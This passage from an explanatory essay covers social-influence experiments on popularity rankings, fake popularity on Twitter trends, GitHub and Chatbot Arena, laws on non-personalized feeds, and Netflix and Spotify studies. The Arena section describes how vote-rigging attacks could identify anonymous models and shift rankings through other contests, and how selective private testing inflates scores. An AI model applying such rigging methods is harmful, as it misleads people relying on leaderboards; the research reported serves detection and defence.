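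A popularity list can quite easily keep a slightly worse item on top, but it can keep a much worse one there only if a large part of the audience is passive. In the music markets, a song that overtook its neighbour moved up one place out of 48, which changed its exposure only a little, and van de Rijt suggests that this let good songs climb step by step. On a service that plays the top item automatically, exposure does not rise gradually with rank in this way.

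### Other markets, and what makers do

The basic music result has held up with other audiences and other products. In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) repeated the experiment with 2,930 people, mostly adults, and got similar results, even though these participants' tastes and behaviour differed a good deal from those of the teenagers.

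In 2020, Epstein and colleagues replaced the songs with AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals, which nobody could have seen before. They collected 2,370 votes from 549 people in 16 worlds. Visible votes raised the Gini coefficient by 0.077, from a base of about 0.62, and also raised unpredictability. In one of the two layouts, a list, the pictures with the most votes came first even for people who could not see the votes. The extra inequality there was therefore beyond any effect of position, and came from the visible numbers and the larger size of popular pictures. The study fell short of its planned 1,000 participants, and the researchers changed their measure of unpredictability during the study, so the finding on unpredictability is less secure.

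Epstein and colleagues also found that social influence could increase variety. Worlds without visible votes mostly converged on animals with heads, eyes and dog-like features. Several worlds with visible votes moved in their own directions, for instance towards eyeless underwater creatures, and the animals within each world were more varied. The researchers regard this as a benefit in matters of taste, but not where a question has a right answer.

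The number of songs on offer also seems to matter. Epstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Marzia Antenore and co-authors that offered only ten songs and found no effect of social influence. People could try all ten, so they didn't need other people's choices to guide them. Salganik and colleagues likewise suspected that 48 songs were too few to show the full effect. They expected influence to be far stronger in real markets, where people talk to each other and marketing and media attention add to the effect. The experiments may therefore understate both how much luck shapes real charts and how hard it is to correct for it.

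The set of songs in the music markets was fixed, so nobody could write a song in response to the counts. Visitors to the hybrid-animal site could add their own animals, but Epstein and colleagues analysed the votes and the features of the animals that received them, and not how people made them. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) studied both what people made and what they chose. Each of 1,008 participants looked at up to 12 small black-and-white images, chose one, changed between 1 and 24 of its 256 pixels and added the result to the market. Their instructions were to make something that later participants would choose. The experiment ran 128 separate markets for 60 rounds each, and in half of them participants could see how often others had chosen each image.

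Visible popularity raised the Gini coefficient from 0.61 to 0.69, almost the same increase as with the hybrid animals. But here the images became less varied, and markets took longer to move away from their starting points. The task may explain the conflict with the earlier study, since these participants had to start from an image already in the market and competed to be copied.

Gautheron and colleagues estimate that when people chose an image to build on, copying the most popular one mainly replaced choosing at random and did not significantly reduce choices based on the image itself. This fits the music markets, where download counts guided people who had little other information and did not change how they judged the songs.

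The makers became more cautious when they could see the counts. Their odds of turning an image into something fundamentally different were 16 percent lower, and their odds of enlarging an existing pattern were 18 percent higher. For the first 48 rounds, other people rated the resulting images as less attractive and less creative. After that the difference shrank and may have reversed, perhaps because small changes do less damage to an image that is already good, but the data are too limited to be sure. On a commercial service, makers could learn to build on a better melody or a more alarming headline, depending on what made the previous hit popular.

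## How popularity is faked, and who is fooled

Van de Rijt rigged only the starting counts in his experiment. People who fake popularity outside the laboratory can keep adding fake choices, and they can pick lists on which a few fakes have a large effect.

### What a forger pays for

A forger only has to lift an item to a place where people will see it. Suppose a service shows a million visitors the same ten items, and the item in tenth place has 5,000 choices. An item with 400 real choices then needs about 4,600 fake ones, or one for every 217 people who will see it. If $g$ is the gap, $c$ the cost of a fake choice and $N$ the size of the audience, the cost per person reached is

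$$\frac{c\,g}{N}$$

Popularity is easiest to fake on a list that many people look at but few contribute to. A larger audience does not necessarily make faking easier, because it also makes more real choices, which tends to widen the gap that fake choices must close.

Suppose the service instead personalizes, predicting each person's response from the 50 accounts with the most similar histories. The million visitors fall into 1,000 groups of 1,000 people, each group with its own tastes, and an item reaches a group once 20 of those 50 accounts have chosen it. Fake accounts mostly influence the people they resemble, so the forger has to create 20 for each group. Reaching everybody takes 20,000 fake accounts, over four times the 4,600 fake choices needed for the common list. Reaching one particular group takes only 20 fake accounts, while the common list still requires all 4,600 choices.

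On these assumptions, popularity ranking is easier to manipulate for someone who wants to reach everyone, while personalized optimization is easier for someone who wants to reach a particular thousand people, such as those most likely to fall for a health scam. Real tastes overlap, so one fake account may influence several groups, and attacking the personalized system would then take fewer fake accounts than these assumptions imply.

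Someone faking popularity can manipulate a personalized feed without imitating anyone if the feed also takes popularity into account. Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019), in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, mention "like farms", which generate fake likes on Facebook to push posts to the top of people's news feeds.

### What one early vote buys

Acerbi notes that people in small societies had to estimate what was popular from cues. Online services display popularity as a number, which is easier to fake than a crowd in a restaurant.

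In 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published an experiment on how a single fake vote affects a comment's later ratings. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments on a news site similar to Reddit to receive an up-vote, a down-vote or, as a control, no vote. According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with a fake up-vote was 32 percent more likely to rate it favourably, and its final rating was 25 percent higher on average. The effect appeared for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT, "fun" or general news.

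According to the forum post *Meta*, the site did not sort comments by popularity, so the fake vote could not have worked by moving a comment up the page. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, notes that the fake votes did not noticeably attract a different kind of voter. He concludes that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion of the comment. This is more worrying than the finding from the music markets, where counts affected which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Votes on comments may be easier to sway because they don't commit the voter to anything.

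Fake down-votes had no lasting effect on average. Taylor explains that some people added their own down-votes while others up-voted to correct the fake one, and the two reactions cancelled out.

The results were different on Reddit itself, where scores help determine the order in which people see content. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) randomly voted on new posts and comments and recorded the scores four days later, excluding their own votes. Across 93,019 posts, one up-vote raised the final score by 11 percent on average and made a post about 25 percent more likely to score 2,000 or more. A few hugely popular posts dominate such averages, but the difference was statistically significant when the researchers left out the top 1 percent.

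An up-vote did not significantly raise the average score of comments. A down-vote lowered the final score of posts by 5 percent and of comments by 37 percent, which conflicts with the earlier finding that people correct unfair down-votes. This may be because a down-vote on Reddit also moves a comment to where fewer people see it and can correct its score. If so, ranking by score also lets a forger hide a rival's content by down-voting it.

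Some people follow a crowd even when they know it is fake. In *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani, 2025), 1,997 people who knew their opponents were bots each played 11 rounds of a game against 20 of them. Players chose one of two options, and the option that fewer players had chosen paid more. The share of bots choosing one of these, the cooperative option, rose steadily from 10 to 90 percent. About 30 percent of participants shifted with the bots, although this cost them money.

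The researchers told half of the participants that their opponents were bots and described the opponents to the rest as "players." This changed what people believed about their opponents but shifted their choices by only about 1 percentage point. Labeling a count as inflated by bots might therefore have little effect, much like the warnings about targeted advertisements discussed earlier. The 30 percent figure is less reliable because the bots became more cooperative with every round, so a participant who became more cooperative for some other reason would also appear to be following them.

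### Fabricated trends on Twitter

Elmas and colleagues studied Twitter's (now X's) list of trending topics, which shows phrases that many people are currently posting about. Twitter refreshed the list every five minutes and did not check whether the posts it had counted still existed. Attackers in Turkey exploited this by having many accounts post a phrase at almost the same time and delete the posts within minutes.

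The deletions hid the attacks from ordinary users but also made them detectable. The researchers signed up their own account to a "free followers" scheme that they suspected of supplying the attackers. The account soon began to post and delete strings of unrelated words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel", next to phrases that were about to trend. They then searched an archive of 1 percent of all tweets, which also recorded deletions. They counted a trend as attacked if the archive held at least four deleted posts of this kind about it, and if the senders had deleted more than 45 percent of all such posts. On a set of trends they had labelled by hand, this rule produced no false alarms and missed about 1 percent of the attacks.

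The rule identified 19,485 attacked phrases between June 2015 and September 2019, and 108,682 accounts that took part. In the summer of 2019, attacked phrases made up 47.5 percent of the top five trends in Turkey on an average day, and about 20 percent of the top ten worldwide. At least nine in ten of the attacks Elmas and colleagues examined in detail created the trend from nothing. They estimate that 95 percent of attacks got their phrase onto the list, though their method could have missed weak attacks that failed.

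Four posts in a 1 percent sample correspond to about 400 on the whole platform. The smallest attacks that the rule could detect therefore used roughly one post for every 30,000 of Turkey's 11.8 million active users. Faking popularity took far less effort here than in the example of the ten-item list, because millions of people could see the trends but very few were posting about any one phrase in a given five minutes.

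The attackers sold trends to anyone. Of the 6,566 faked phrases from 2019, 2,131 were illicit advertisements, mostly for betting sites. Another 1,219 were appeals to the government, for example for jobs or pardons, and 802 were political. One network of accounts promoted 80 phrases for the main opposition party and 80 for the ruling party.

Getting a topic onto the trends list did not guarantee that other people would post about it. One fake trend advertised a café, and only the attackers' own accounts posted about it. But in September 2018, attackers put a slogan on the list that told Syrians to get out, and it drew wide public attention, much of it negative. Several academic studies later attributed the slogan to the public, so the fake trend misled researchers who were using trends to find out what Turks thought.

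Some owners of the attacking accounts were victims too. Elmas and colleagues inspected 1,031 of the accounts, and almost half appeared to belong to real people who were still using them. Thirteen owners they contacted either did not know about the attacks or had not been able to stop them. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) notes that fake trends also advertised a website that stole people's login details. Attackers could use those details to take over more accounts and create more fake trends.

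Elmas and colleagues reported the problem to Twitter in July 2019 and again in June 2020, and the attacks were still going on in February 2021. After followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory took over the trend #SaveTheChildren, many people used the hashtag #UntrendOctober to call on Twitter to stop curating trends altogether.

### Suspected fake stars on GitHub

On GitHub, the main website for sharing open-source software, users can star a project to bookmark it or show appreciation. Developers often use the number of stars to choose software, and some investors use it to judge start-ups. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that searches for two suspicious patterns. One is an account that gives a single star and does almost nothing else. The other is a group of at least 50 accounts that star the same projects at around the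 same times.

The tool flagged 6 million of the 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. Many of these went to popular projects whose owners had probably not asked for them, perhaps to make the fake accounts look normal. The researchers therefore narrowed the list to 18,617 projects where suspected fakes made up more than half of the stars in at least one month and more than a tenth overall.

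The researchers could not check directly whether a star was fake, so they checked whether the flagged projects were still on GitHub. Ninety percent were gone, compared with 5 percent of a random sample. The tool also detected 81 percent of the projects in a known malware campaign. These checks suggest that most of the flagged projects were doing something illegitimate, but some individual flags may be wrong.

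In July 2024, about one in six GitHub projects that gained at least 50 stars had a suspected fake-star campaign behind it. Yet of the 18,617 projects with suspected campaigns, only 78 ever appeared in an archive of GitHub's Trending page, though the archive covers only five programming languages. He and colleagues take this as a sign that GitHub's trending algorithm filters out most fake popularity. Given what happened in Turkey, how easily a trending list can be captured seems to depend heavily on how the platform builds it.

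Fake stars can still mislead people who reach a project in some other way and see the star count beside its name. The researchers estimated how well fake stars attract real ones by tracking projects month by month. A project with 10 percent more new fake stars gained about 0.7 percent more real stars the next month and 0.3 percent more the month after. By comparison, a project with 10 percent more new real stars gained 3.6 percent more real stars the next month. In later months, projects with more fake stars gained slightly fewer real ones. The fake stars may not have caused this, since a careless developer might both buy stars and neglect the project.

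This resembles the self-correction that van de Rijt described, but it comes too late for many victims. About 84 percent of the flagged projects were active for less than ten days. Many of the deleted ones had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools, and He and colleagues infer that most were malware in disguise. One project, no longer on GitHub, looked like a blockchain application but stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. At least 109 of its 111 stars were probably fake. Someone running such a scam needs a respectable number of stars for only a few days, so it doesn't matter to them whether the project attracts real ones two months later.

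### False votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Everyone sees the same leaderboard, as with popularity ranking, but the score also takes account of how strong each model's opponents were. If models $a$ and $b$ have scores $r_a$ and $r_b$, the chance that a voter prefers $a$ is

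$$P(a \text{ beats } b)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_b-r_a)/400}}$$

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of the time, and one with a 17-point lead about 52 percent. The site chooses the scores that best fit all the recorded votes.

Anonymity solves one problem of the music markets, because voters cannot favour the leader if they do not know which model it is. But it may not stop forgers from voting for a chosen model. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that an attacker could identify which model had written a reply with more than 95 percent accuracy. In an offline copy of the site, roughly a thousand votes were then enough to change the leaderboard.

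*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) gives a much higher figure for this simple approach, more than 10,000 votes to gain a single place. The two figures count different things, as the smaller one includes only votes in contests that involve the chosen model. Arena had more than 190 models and picked the contestants itself, so a forger would have to go through many other contests before the chosen model appeared.

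Min and colleagues found that a forger can use those other contests too. The site estimates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can change the chosen model's position, for instance by lowering the rival just above it. The researchers tested this on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. When the forger used every contest, hundreds of false votes could improve a model's ranking. In one demonstration, a small Microsoft model rose 15 places, compared with one place under normal voting.

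Both studies simulated their attacks to avoid contaminating the real leaderboard, and a live attacker would also have to get past the site's security. Arena already limited how fast people could vote, blocked bots and looked for malicious users. It worked with the researchers behind the thousand-vote estimate to add more defences, which by their analysis made an attack substantially more expensive. The incentive to cheat is still strong, because the news media and much of the AI industry follow the ranking and a few hundred votes is a small number to fake.

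### Climbing the leaderboard with real votes

A company can also rise in a ranking without fake votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

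Each score is estimated from a limited number of votes, so it is partly luck, and picking the highest score tends to pick a lucky one. If all the versions are equally good and each score has a typical error of 10 points, the highest of two scores will be about 6 points too high on average, the highest of ten about 15, and the highest of 27 about 20.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and models from four other companies or laboratories scored in between. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. But this does not answer the criticism, because a company can exploit noise by choosing which score to publish.

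The size of the advantage is harder to settle. Simulations by Singh and colleagues produced gains of 50 points or more, which Arena attributed to an arbitrary assumption about how much the scores vary. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. It also pointed out that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. If a score is 20 points too high after 2,000 votes, another 2,000 votes not used in the selection will cut the error to about 10. By then the company may have announced its place on the leaderboard.

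Part of the gain from private testing may be real, because the versions usually differ and voters may truly prefer the winner. Arena's team wrote in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

Singh and colleagues worry that companies are learning to please Arena's voters at the expense of more general improvement. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. To test how much such data helps, they trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

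The Llama 4 release showed how a company could use voters' preferences to mislead people who read the leaderboard. Meta entered an experimental version that Arena described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it added a separate entry for the version the public could download. The votes for the experimental version were genuine, so a search for bots would not have found anything wrong.

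Arena has since tightened its rules. Under the policy Arena (2026) last updated in April, an unreleased model's score is preliminary until the official release. The company must publicly commit to making the model available within two weeks of the score's publication, and must give Arena access to it for at least 30 days. If the company withdraws access sooner, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the model again.

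## What happens when personalization is switched off

Several governments have passed laws based on the idea that a feed is safer when it does not use personal data. These laws require platforms either to offer such a feed or to make it the default for minors, but they leave platforms much of the choice of what to show instead.

### The European option

Under Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things like a person's interests or behaviour. The personalized feed can remain the default.

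With personalization off, TikTok shows the mixture of locally and globally popular videos described earlier. This is close to ranking by popularity, but as long as most users keep the personalized feed, a video's popularity will partly depend on which videos that feed showed them.

Switching off personalization also leaves the rest of the app's design unchanged, so a feed of popular videos can still scroll endlessly and play automatically. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications as well as highly personalized recommendations. TikTok rejected the findings, which are not a final decision.

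### New York's rules

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, enacted in 2024, makes a non-personalized feed the default for everyone under 18. The state's attorney general released the final rules on July 28, 2026, and they take effect on January 25, 2027, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Platforms will have to check users' ages and get a parent's consent before showing a minor an "addictive feed". They can't turn away minors whose parents refuse, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). The rules apply to platforms where such feeds account for at least 20 percent of monthly users' time.

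Under the rules, a feed of users' posts counts as addictive if it selects or orders them using information persistently associated with the viewer or the viewer's device, or using the viewer's earlier interactions with such posts. The definition depends on the data a feed uses, not on whether the feed is compulsive, so a feed that used someone's history to help them stop scrolling could count as addictive, while a popularity chart of gripping videos would not.

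The New York State Senate's *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids act* (2023) gives chronological feeds as an example of what minors may still see. The bill does not mention popularity, but a list sorted by overall popularity appears to be legal, because its order is the same for everyone and so requires no information about the viewer. The viewer's own likes do count toward the total, which a very literal reader could object to, but a few likes among thousands hardly tailor the list to anyone.

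It is less clear whether the bill would allow popularity lists for smaller groups without parental consent. A platform that showed a 15-year-old girl what was popular among other 15-year-old girls would probably need her parents' consent, because it would be using stored information about her to select posts. A list for the town where her phone is located is harder to classify. The bill exempts information that is not persistently associated with the user, which might cover her current location but not a home address saved in her profile.

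The rules may not take effect on time. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, asked a federal court on November 23, 2026 to block them (*NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules*, 2026). NetChoice argues that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech, and that age checks burden adults who want to keep their personalized feeds. It also objects in *New York's Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* that no platform can measure the 20 percent threshold in advance.

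### What the courts decided about California

California's SB 976, also from 2024, restricted personalized feeds and visible like counts for minors unless a parent agreed otherwise. NetChoice asked the courts to suspend the law while they considered whether it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A district court suspended two provisions. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then ruled on the others in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* in September 2025.

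| Provision | Position after the ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No personalized feeds for minors without parental consent | In force | NetChoice could not sue for its members without details of each one's algorithm, and had too little evidence about other services |
| Like and share counts hidden by default in personalized feeds | Blocked | The rule restricted speech because of its content, and the state had less restrictive ways to protect minors |
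| Minors' accounts private by default | In force | The rule did not depend on content and fitted its purpose well enough |
| Age checks from 2027 | Not decided | The state had not yet written the detailed rules |
| Limits on notifications, and annual reports on minors | Still blocked | California did not appeal against the district court's decision |

The Ninth Circuit left the limits on feeds in force without deciding that they were constitutional. It reasoned that some algorithms express a platform's own message, while one that responds only to how users act "probably is not expressive". Popularity rankings also respond only to how users act, so the same reasoning might let a state restrict them. The judges treated displayed like counts differently, as statements by the platform about a post.

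Hiding the counts might have reduced social influence, but the provision covered only counts inside personalized feeds. Even with the whole law in force, a platform could have shown minors a popularity list with the number of likes beside each post. The second music-market experiment used roughly these conditions, and the songs' success became more unequal and less predictable.

Meta, TikTok and Google later asked for the law to be suspended too. Judge Edward Davila refused on August 5, 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). He called a personalized feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". That may be a fair answer to whether a platform is expressing a message, but feeds can do more than reflect interests. In the model by Rossi and colleagues, a feed that only followed a reader's clicks still made the reader more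 partisan.

In November 2026 the same three companies filed separate suits against California's newer law, which bars personalized feeds for under-16s, according to the Associated Press's *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children* (2026). They argue that the law violates the First Amendment. They also rely on Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*.

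### A simulated swap at Netflix

The closest estimate of what a popularity list would do to a large service comes from Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. They modelled the choices of about two million US Netflix users among roughly 7,000 titles over 35 days in early 2025. The model gives each title a score for each user:

$$\text{score} = \text{match with the user's taste} + \text{bonus if Netflix recommends it}$$

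The taste part comes from what the user has watched before, and the bonus depends on the title and where it appears on the page. If $s_j$ is the score of title $j$, the chance that the user watches it on a given day is

$$P(j)=\frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

where the 1 stands for watching nothing.

Suppose there are only two titles, and a user's taste scores are −2 for A and −1 for B. Without recommendations, the user has a 33 percent chance of watching something. Recommending A, which adds 1 to its score, raises that chance to 42 percent, while the same boost for B raises it to 53 percent. A recommendation therefore increases viewing more among people who already lean towards the title, and a list that puts A first for everyone loses much of its effect on people who prefer B.

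Zielnicki and colleagues then replaced Netflix's recommendations in the model with three alternatives. The table shows the changes from the current system.

| Recommendations | Engagement | Concentration | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Older personalized method | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |

Engagement here is the chance that someone watches anything on a given day, so the popularity list reduced viewing days by 12 percent, but not necessarily viewing time. Netflix would lose 16 percent by recommending at random, and a popularity list would recover only about a quarter of that loss.

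The concentration measure is the sum of each title's squared share of viewing. Four equally popular titles give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and two give 0.5. A rise of 42.5 percent is equivalent to the number of equally popular titles falling by about 30 percent. The Gini coefficient hardly changed, probably because it compares all 7,000 titles and most of them have few viewers under any of these rules.

The older personalized method represents each user and title as a list of numbers, like the systems in the opening section. It concentrated viewing almost as much as the popularity list did. So personalization does not automatically spread viewing more widely, and part of the variety on Netflix today depends on which personalized algorithm it uses. The simulation used a basic, untuned version of the older method.

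Netflix did not switch off personalization for this study. The researchers checked the model against a five-week experiment in which they showed some categories of titles more often and others less, with about a million users in each of eight groups. The model predicted quite well how viewing would shift between titles, with a correlation of 0.86. But the experiment's changes were similar in size to those in Netflix's routine tests, and replacing every recommendation would be a much larger change. Zielnicki and colleagues think the true losses would probably be larger than the model estimates, because users would come to trust the recommendations less.

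The simulated list also used a little personal data, since it left out titles the user had already watched. All but one of the researchers worked for Netflix and had a financial stake in it, and the other was a paid contractor. The researchers avoid precise claims about users' welfare and do not say that users would be 12 percent worse off.

### A field experiment at Spotify

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that Spotify ran in spring 2019 on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Each user saw a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try". For some, a model chose the ten using their music history and demographic details. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their own gender, age group and country, so they did not all get the same list.

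Personalization increased the number of podcast streams per user by 28.9 percent over two weeks. Nearly all of the increase came from people who would otherwise not have played any podcast. Those who would have listened anyway streamed very slightly less. The recommendation shelf disappeared once someone had played or followed a podcast, so the experiment mainly shows that personalization is good at getting people to start listening.

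To measure the range of each person's listening, Holtz and colleagues used Shannon entropy. If $s_c$ is the share of a person's streams in category $c$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_c s_c \ln s_c$$

Entropy measures how varied a person's listening is. It is zero for someone who listens only to comedy and 0.69 for someone who divides their listening equally between comedy and news. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5 percent lower with personalization. A drop of that size would move the second listener from an equal split to about 70–30.

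This does not prove that personalization narrowed anyone's listening. People who played a podcast only because of the personalized shelf averaged about 1.5 streams, and a single stream of a podcast with one category tag has an entropy of zero. Adding many such people to the group lowers its average entropy even if nobody else's listening changes. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents a causal reading of the comparison.

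The difference between one listener's mix of categories and another's, which the researchers call intragroup diversity, rose by 5.96 percent with personalization. This fits the Netflix result, since in both cases more people ended up with the same things under popularity ranking. The variety each person sees and the variety across the whole audience can move in opposite directions. If four people each watch a different programme, and a common list then leads them all to watch the same two, each person sees more variety but the audience as a whole sees less.

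Holtz and colleagues cite a field experiment by Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar that found the reverse of Spotify's pattern. Recommendations left individual variety unchanged or slightly higher and reduced variety overall. Holtz and colleagues attribute the difference to different algorithms, settings and measures. A law that switches off personalization could therefore broaden what people see on one service and narrow it on another.

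Online shopping provides some evidence too. Zielnicki and colleagues cite work on the furniture retailer Wayfair among studies in which personalized recommendations increased consumption compared with non-personalized ones. Buying a sofa is better evidence that someone wanted it than clicking on a video is, because the sofa costs money. California's SB 976 does not cover services where users interact only through purchases or product reviews, so it would not affect most shops' recommendations.

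### Who loses under one list

People whose tastes differ from the majority's, like the four fans of video B in the earlier example, have the most to lose. The Ninth Circuit pointed out that minors can still search for any post or follow its creator. New York's rules also allow feeds from followed accounts. These options would help a fan of B who already knows the video exists, but people often learn about videos through recommendations.

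Content makers lose too, though not equally. Zielnicki and colleagues studied why a typical person to whom Netflix recommends a title is much more likely to watch it than an average user who does not get the recommendation. About 51 percent of the difference arises because Netflix recommends titles to people who would be more likely to watch them even without a recommendation. Another 7 percent is the effect a recommendation would have on anyone. The remaining 42 percent arises because the people Netflix picks respond more strongly to the recommendation than others would.

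That last part was largest for moderately popular titles. The biggest hits appeal to nearly everyone and need less targeting, while the smallest titles may be too obscure for Netflix to find their audience. A popularity list would therefore hurt a well-liked Korean drama or a good series about chess more than it would hurt the biggest hits.

New creators face a harder problem, because an item nobody has seen has a count of zero. Most viewing that starts from a Netflix recommendation comes from the first 100 titles on a user's page. If everyone had the same 100, the other 6,900 or so would get almost no exposure from recommendations, however good they were. A personalized system can try a new title on a few hundred people who seem likely to enjoy it, and show it to more if they do. But the weaker results for the smallest titles suggest this does not always work.

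Some of the makers who lose their audience when everyone gets the same list may have been profiting from people's weaknesses, as the maker of video C was. We can't tell from the Netflix figures which makers were doing this and which were like the one behind the chess series.

### Whether less watching is a loss

Netflix treats a 12 percent fall in engagement as a loss, but New York's legislators might regard the same fall as a success, since their bill targets feeds that keep young people online longer than they otherwise would be. Both could be right, because some of the lost time may have been worthwhile to users and some may not.

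Suppose each of the ten viewers would happily watch 30 minutes of their favourite video. Under personalized optimization, eight of them do, while the two anxious viewers, one a fan of A and the other a fan of B, watch C for 90 minutes and regret 60 of them. The total is 8 × 30 + 2 × 90 = 420 minutes. The service then switches to a common list with A on top. The six fans of A watch it for 30 minutes each, and the four fans of B stop after 10 minutes, so the total falls to 220.

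The anxious viewers regretted 120 of the 200 lost minutes, and the fans of B would have enjoyed the other 80. The service's records show only the combined loss of 200. If C had not existed, total viewing would have fallen from 300 minutes to 220, and all 80 lost minutes would have been a real loss to viewers.

The studies give some hints about whether people valued the time they spent or spent it compulsively. The extra podcast listening on Spotify came mostly from people playing one or two podcasts for the first time, which does not look much like compulsion. Zielnicki and colleagues say that engagement and variety are associated with customers' long-term satisfaction and with keeping their subscriptions. That is some evidence that people value the service, though people who watch compulsively may also keep their subscriptions.

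Neither service is a typical target of these laws. New York's bill covers text, images and videos that users create or share, which leaves out podcasts and Netflix's films and series. A two-hour film probably gives people more chances to stop than an endless feed of short clips does. People might be glad to lose a larger share of the minutes cut from TikTok, but neither study can show this.

### Why none of these figures measures manipulation

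The Netflix and Spotify researchers counted what people played, which does not show why they played it. So the 42 percent of the Netflix difference that comes from stronger responses may include both films people were delighted to discover and films they were too tired to resist.

Comparing TikTok users who switch off personalization with those who don't would not isolate the effect of the feed, because people who look for the setting may already be more worried about their habits or better at controlling them. Isolating that effect requires a comparison in which users don't choose their own feed.

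New York's rules could provide such a comparison if they take effect. From late January 2027, most 17-year-olds whose parents have not consented would get a feed without personalization, while 18-year-olds could keep theirs. The two groups are otherwise much alike. But the same rules stop platforms from notifying minors about personalized feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. without parental consent, which could reduce late-night use by itself. ZwillGen reports that an age check may wrongly classify up to 15 percent of 17-year-olds as adults. Some platforms may also replace the personalized feed with the newest posts instead of the most popular ones. Researchers would still have to ask the teenagers whether they had wanted to keep watching.

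## How much weight to give popularity, and what to count instead

Play counts do not show whether people valued what they played. A service that ranks content by plays could give popularity less weight or count something else. The better choice depends on whether the errors in people's choices cancel out in the total or whether many people make the same error.

### Why copying weakens a crowd

Suppose $n$ people each judge an item with a typical error of $s$, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of $r$. The variance of their average judgment is

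$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

The second term in the brackets shrinks as more people join, but the first does not. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI judges, uses this to show that $n$ judges with correlation $r$ are worth $n/(1+(n-1)r)$ independent ones, and never more than $1/r$. With a correlation of 0.1, a crowd of 100 is worth about nine independent judges, and a crowd of a million is worth ten.

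The correlation doesn't have to come from copying. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, considers twelve evaluators whose similar training gives their biases a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores reduces those biases only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, but it cuts random error to 29% of a single evaluator's.

Showing people a common score also makes their errors correlated. Suppose each person's own judgment of a film and the displayed score are both typically off by 20 points out of 100. If everyone gives the displayed score a quarter of the weight, each person's typical error falls to about 16 points, because the two errors partly cancel. But everyone's judgment now includes a quarter of the score's error. Their errors have a correlation of 0.1, and the average of a million people's judgments is still typically off by 5 points. Without the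 displayed score, it would typically have been off by 0.02.

That assumes the private errors are unbiased. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) also allows for judgments that are too high or too low on average. It measures accuracy by the average squared error, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. A larger crowd can reduce only the variance, so a bias that everyone shares remains, as in the earlier example of pooled viewing times.

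### What the experiments found

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested how copying affects people's answers to factual questions. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. Each student gave five estimates per question and earned money for those close to the truth. Depending on the question, students saw the group's average between rounds, everyone's individual estimates, or no information about the others' answers.

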